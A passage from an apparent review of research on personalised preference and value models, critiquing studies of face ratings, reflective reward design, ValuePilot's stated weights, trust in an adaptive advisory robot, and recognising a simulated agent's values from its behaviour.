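The average weights of all the other participants are a more demanding comparison. Averaging partly cancels the errors in individual estimates, so the average may predict better than weights learned from a handful of the user's own choices, even if the user's preferences are unusual. Researchers therefore often combine the two, relying more on the individual's data as it accumulates.

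Higashi's results suggest how much personal weights might add. Among 2,501 people who rated the attractiveness of faces, the average of other people's ratings correlated at 0.590 with an individual's ratings. Adjusting the model to the individual, using 20 of their own ratings, raised the correlation to 0.622. For works of art, the same kind of adjustment raised the correlation by 0.092 with 20 ratings and by 0.123 with 100.

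People gave different weights to the same facial features but generally agreed on whether more or less of each was better. With art, 28% of raters leaned against the majority's preference between abstract and figurative works. Travel is probably more like faces, since hardly anyone wants a slower or more expensive trip. A stranger's weights will therefore often predict a user's ratings fairly well, and the user's own weights can predict them better only on trips that require trading one consideration against another.

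#### Personal models of respect and of car crashes

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built a model of each participant's judgements and tested it on that person's new judgements. In the first study, 21 people judged whether a character in a simple computer game behaved respectfully as it gathered apples in a field divided into four orchards with different owners. In the second, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should put at risk in an unavoidable crash.

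Participants first discussed examples with a system based on GPT-3.5. It suggested which features they seemed to be using and which others they might consider, and asked about a case it was unsure of. The whole conversation then served as instructions for a language model to judge new cases as the participant would. Participants also labelled 50 scenarios, and the researchers tested the models on 20 not used for training.

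The figures for respect in the table are balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on respectful and disrespectful cases, so that guessing scores 50%.

| Model | Respect | Car crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's own, with the reflective conversation | 68% | 65% |
| Participant's own, without it | 59% | 53% |
| Participant's own neural network, 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
| Shared neural network, 30 labels from each participant | 48% | 77% |

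Blair and colleagues interpret the shared network's failure in the first study as evidence that people's ideas of respect varied widely. That probably explains only part of the failure. Participants agreed with one another more than chance would predict (kappa = 0.336), so a network that had learned what they had in common should have scored above 50%. The network may have been bad at the task. In the second study, where agreement was higher (kappa = 0.460), the shared network did about as well as the personal ones. With a different type of network that worked from images, the shared version scored 77% and the personal ones 67%.

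The shared network also differs from another participant's model. All participants labelled the same 50 scenarios, so the researchers could have tested each participant's model on everyone else's labels, but they don't report this. If each model had predicted its owner's labels clearly better than other participants' labels, that would have been more direct evidence that it had captured something personal.

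The benefit of the reflective conversation is also uncertain because participants labelled the scenarios after it, and some said in interviews that the system's suggestions had changed their idea of respect. The conversation may therefore have helped the model partly by bringing participants' judgements closer to the features the system had suggested. Collecting labels before the conversation as well would have shown whether this happened.

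These judgements were also simpler than intervention ratings. Participants said which behaviour was respectful or which outcome they would choose, but not how strongly they felt or whether they would make any effort to change it.

#### Stated weights and rankings of actions

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ValuePilot*, came closer to testing weights, because their 40 participants gave numerical ones. Each person rated the importance of curiosity, energy, security, happiness, intimacy and fairness from 0 to 1, and could revise these ratings after three practice questions. Participants then ranked actions in 11 household scenarios by how willing they would be to take them.

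The researchers trained a model on about 100,000 actions that GPT-4 wrote and scored on the six values. The model combined scores like these with a participant's weights to predict that person's rankings. The main measure of success is the average overlap between the predicted and actual rankings, calculated for the top action, then the top two, then the top three and so on.

| | Average overlap | First choice correct |
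|---|---|---|
| Full model | 73.2% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5, given the participant's weights | 69.2% | 38.0% |
| Model without the participant's weights | 61.1% | 31.8% |

The overlap figures look better than they are, because a random order would average 55% with ten actions to rank and 60% with five. The model without personal weights was not far above chance by this measure, although the difference between it and the full model is still substantial.

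That difference doesn't show that each person's own weights were needed. The model without personal weights counted all six values equally. If most participants cared more about security than curiosity, almost anyone's weights would have done better than equal weights. Swapping weights between participants at random would have been a simple check, and replacing each participant's weights with the average of the other 39 participants' weights would have been a stricter one.

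The instructions may also have strengthened the relationship, because the researchers asked participants to be guided by the weights they had just stated when they ranked the actions. A participant who said they valued curiosity might choose differently at home.

### Trust and agreement with a robot

Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, collected stated weights, learned weights and a rating after every decision. They didn't compare the three measures decision by decision, but their experiment shows how someone could.

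The 24 participants searched 40 sites for threats in a game. At each site, they could send in an armoured robot first, which took about 15 seconds, or enter at once and lose health if there was a threat. A second, advisory robot recommended one of these options, and the participant decided. Before each mission, participants used a slider to show how much they cared about saving health compared with saving time. After each site, they rated their trust in the advisory robot from 0 to 100.

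Every participant completed three missions, each with a different version of the advisory robot. One version used fixed weights and assumed that the participant shared them. Another learned the participant's weights but still based its recommendations on its own weights. The third, adaptive version adopted the weights it learned.

| | Fixed weights | Learned but kept its own | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
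| Average trust | 42 | 45 | 65 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Performance score | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

Participants trusted the adaptive robot significantly more than either of the others and followed its advice more often. Differences in performance weren't statistically significant. Performance was the only measure that used the slider weights, which set how much remaining health and time counted towards the score.

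The increase in agreement is partly circular because the adaptive robot learned from the participant's decisions to follow or reject its advice, then recommended what the participant seemed likely to do. Higher agreement shows that the robot could predict their decisions, but it isn't independent evidence that the robot had learned what they valued. A more demanding test would be to learn the weights in one mission and use them unchanged in another.

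Including a robot that used another participant's learned weights would also help. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that people are generally likely to care more about health than time in this game. If the fixed weights were too risky for most participants, almost any participant's weights might have earned more trust.

The way the robot learned also shows why acceptance is weak evidence. It assumed that people sometimes follow advice because they trust the robot, and otherwise choose according to their own weights:

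P(follow) = trust + (1 − trust) × P(choosing that action anyway)

Suppose trust is 0.6 and the robot is comparing two possible sets of weights. Under the first, the participant would choose the recommended action anyway 90% of the time, and under the second, 20% of the time. With trust included, they would follow the advice 96% of the time under the first set and 68% under the second. If they follow it, the odds shift towards the first set by a factor of 1.4, compared with 4.5 if there were no trust. If they reject it, the odds shift towards the second set by a factor of 8 at any level of trust below 1.

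The experiment produced up to 2,880 trust ratings, one for each participant at each site. A researcher could estimate each recommendation's shortfall from the slider weights, the time each option took and the threat level shown before the decision, then check whether trust fell more after larger shortfalls. But participants rated their trust after learning whether there had been a threat. Someone who wanted to be careful might agree with the advice to send in the armoured robot, then trust the adviser less after finding no threat because the robot had wasted time.

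In the researchers' simulations, a very cautious person paired with an equally cautious robot often ended up with little trust in it, because the simulated person judged each recommendation by its result and the precautions were often unnecessary. Trust also depends on what the robot did at earlier sites. Asking participants whether they would override each recommendation, before revealing the outcome, would give a rating that better reflects the recommendation itself.

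### Recognising an agent's values from its behaviour

Ratings can reflect weights only if people can tell from an agent's behaviour what it prioritises. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, tested this with a simulated agent that decided for itself what to do around the house. They gave it weights on seven values, including achievement, pleasure, novelty and keeping the home in order. An agent that cared most about order might clean the kitchen, while one that cared most about pleasure might play a game.

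Participants saw 16 records of the agent's behaviour, but not the weights, and ranked the seven values by how important they seemed to the agent. The researchers collected three rankings for each record and compared them with 500 random rankings. The participants' rankings were clearly more accurate, although the paper shows the result in a chart and gives no average.

Random rankings are an easy baseline to beat. The agent had to eat and rest whatever its weights were, so a participant who always ranked physical comfort near the top might have done better than chance without learning anything from the record. The researchers could have checked this with the stranger's-weights control, by scoring each ranking against the weights behind a different record.

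In another test, 13 people compared pairs of records and chose the one that better served the agent's values. The paper reports a strong correlation between their choices and a language model's scores. The test is similar to comparing ratings with shortfalls, but the participants knew the weights, so they applied the stated priorities rather than their own.

Recognising an agent's priorities is also different from judging how well it acts on them. The researchers had a language model infer the agent's values under five planning methods. Its rankings matched the true weights about as well for a simple step-by-step planner (0.81, where 1 is a perfect match) as for their own method (0.80). Yet by the language model's scores, the simple planner achieved less than half as much of what the agent valued (a total of 7.6 against 17.1).
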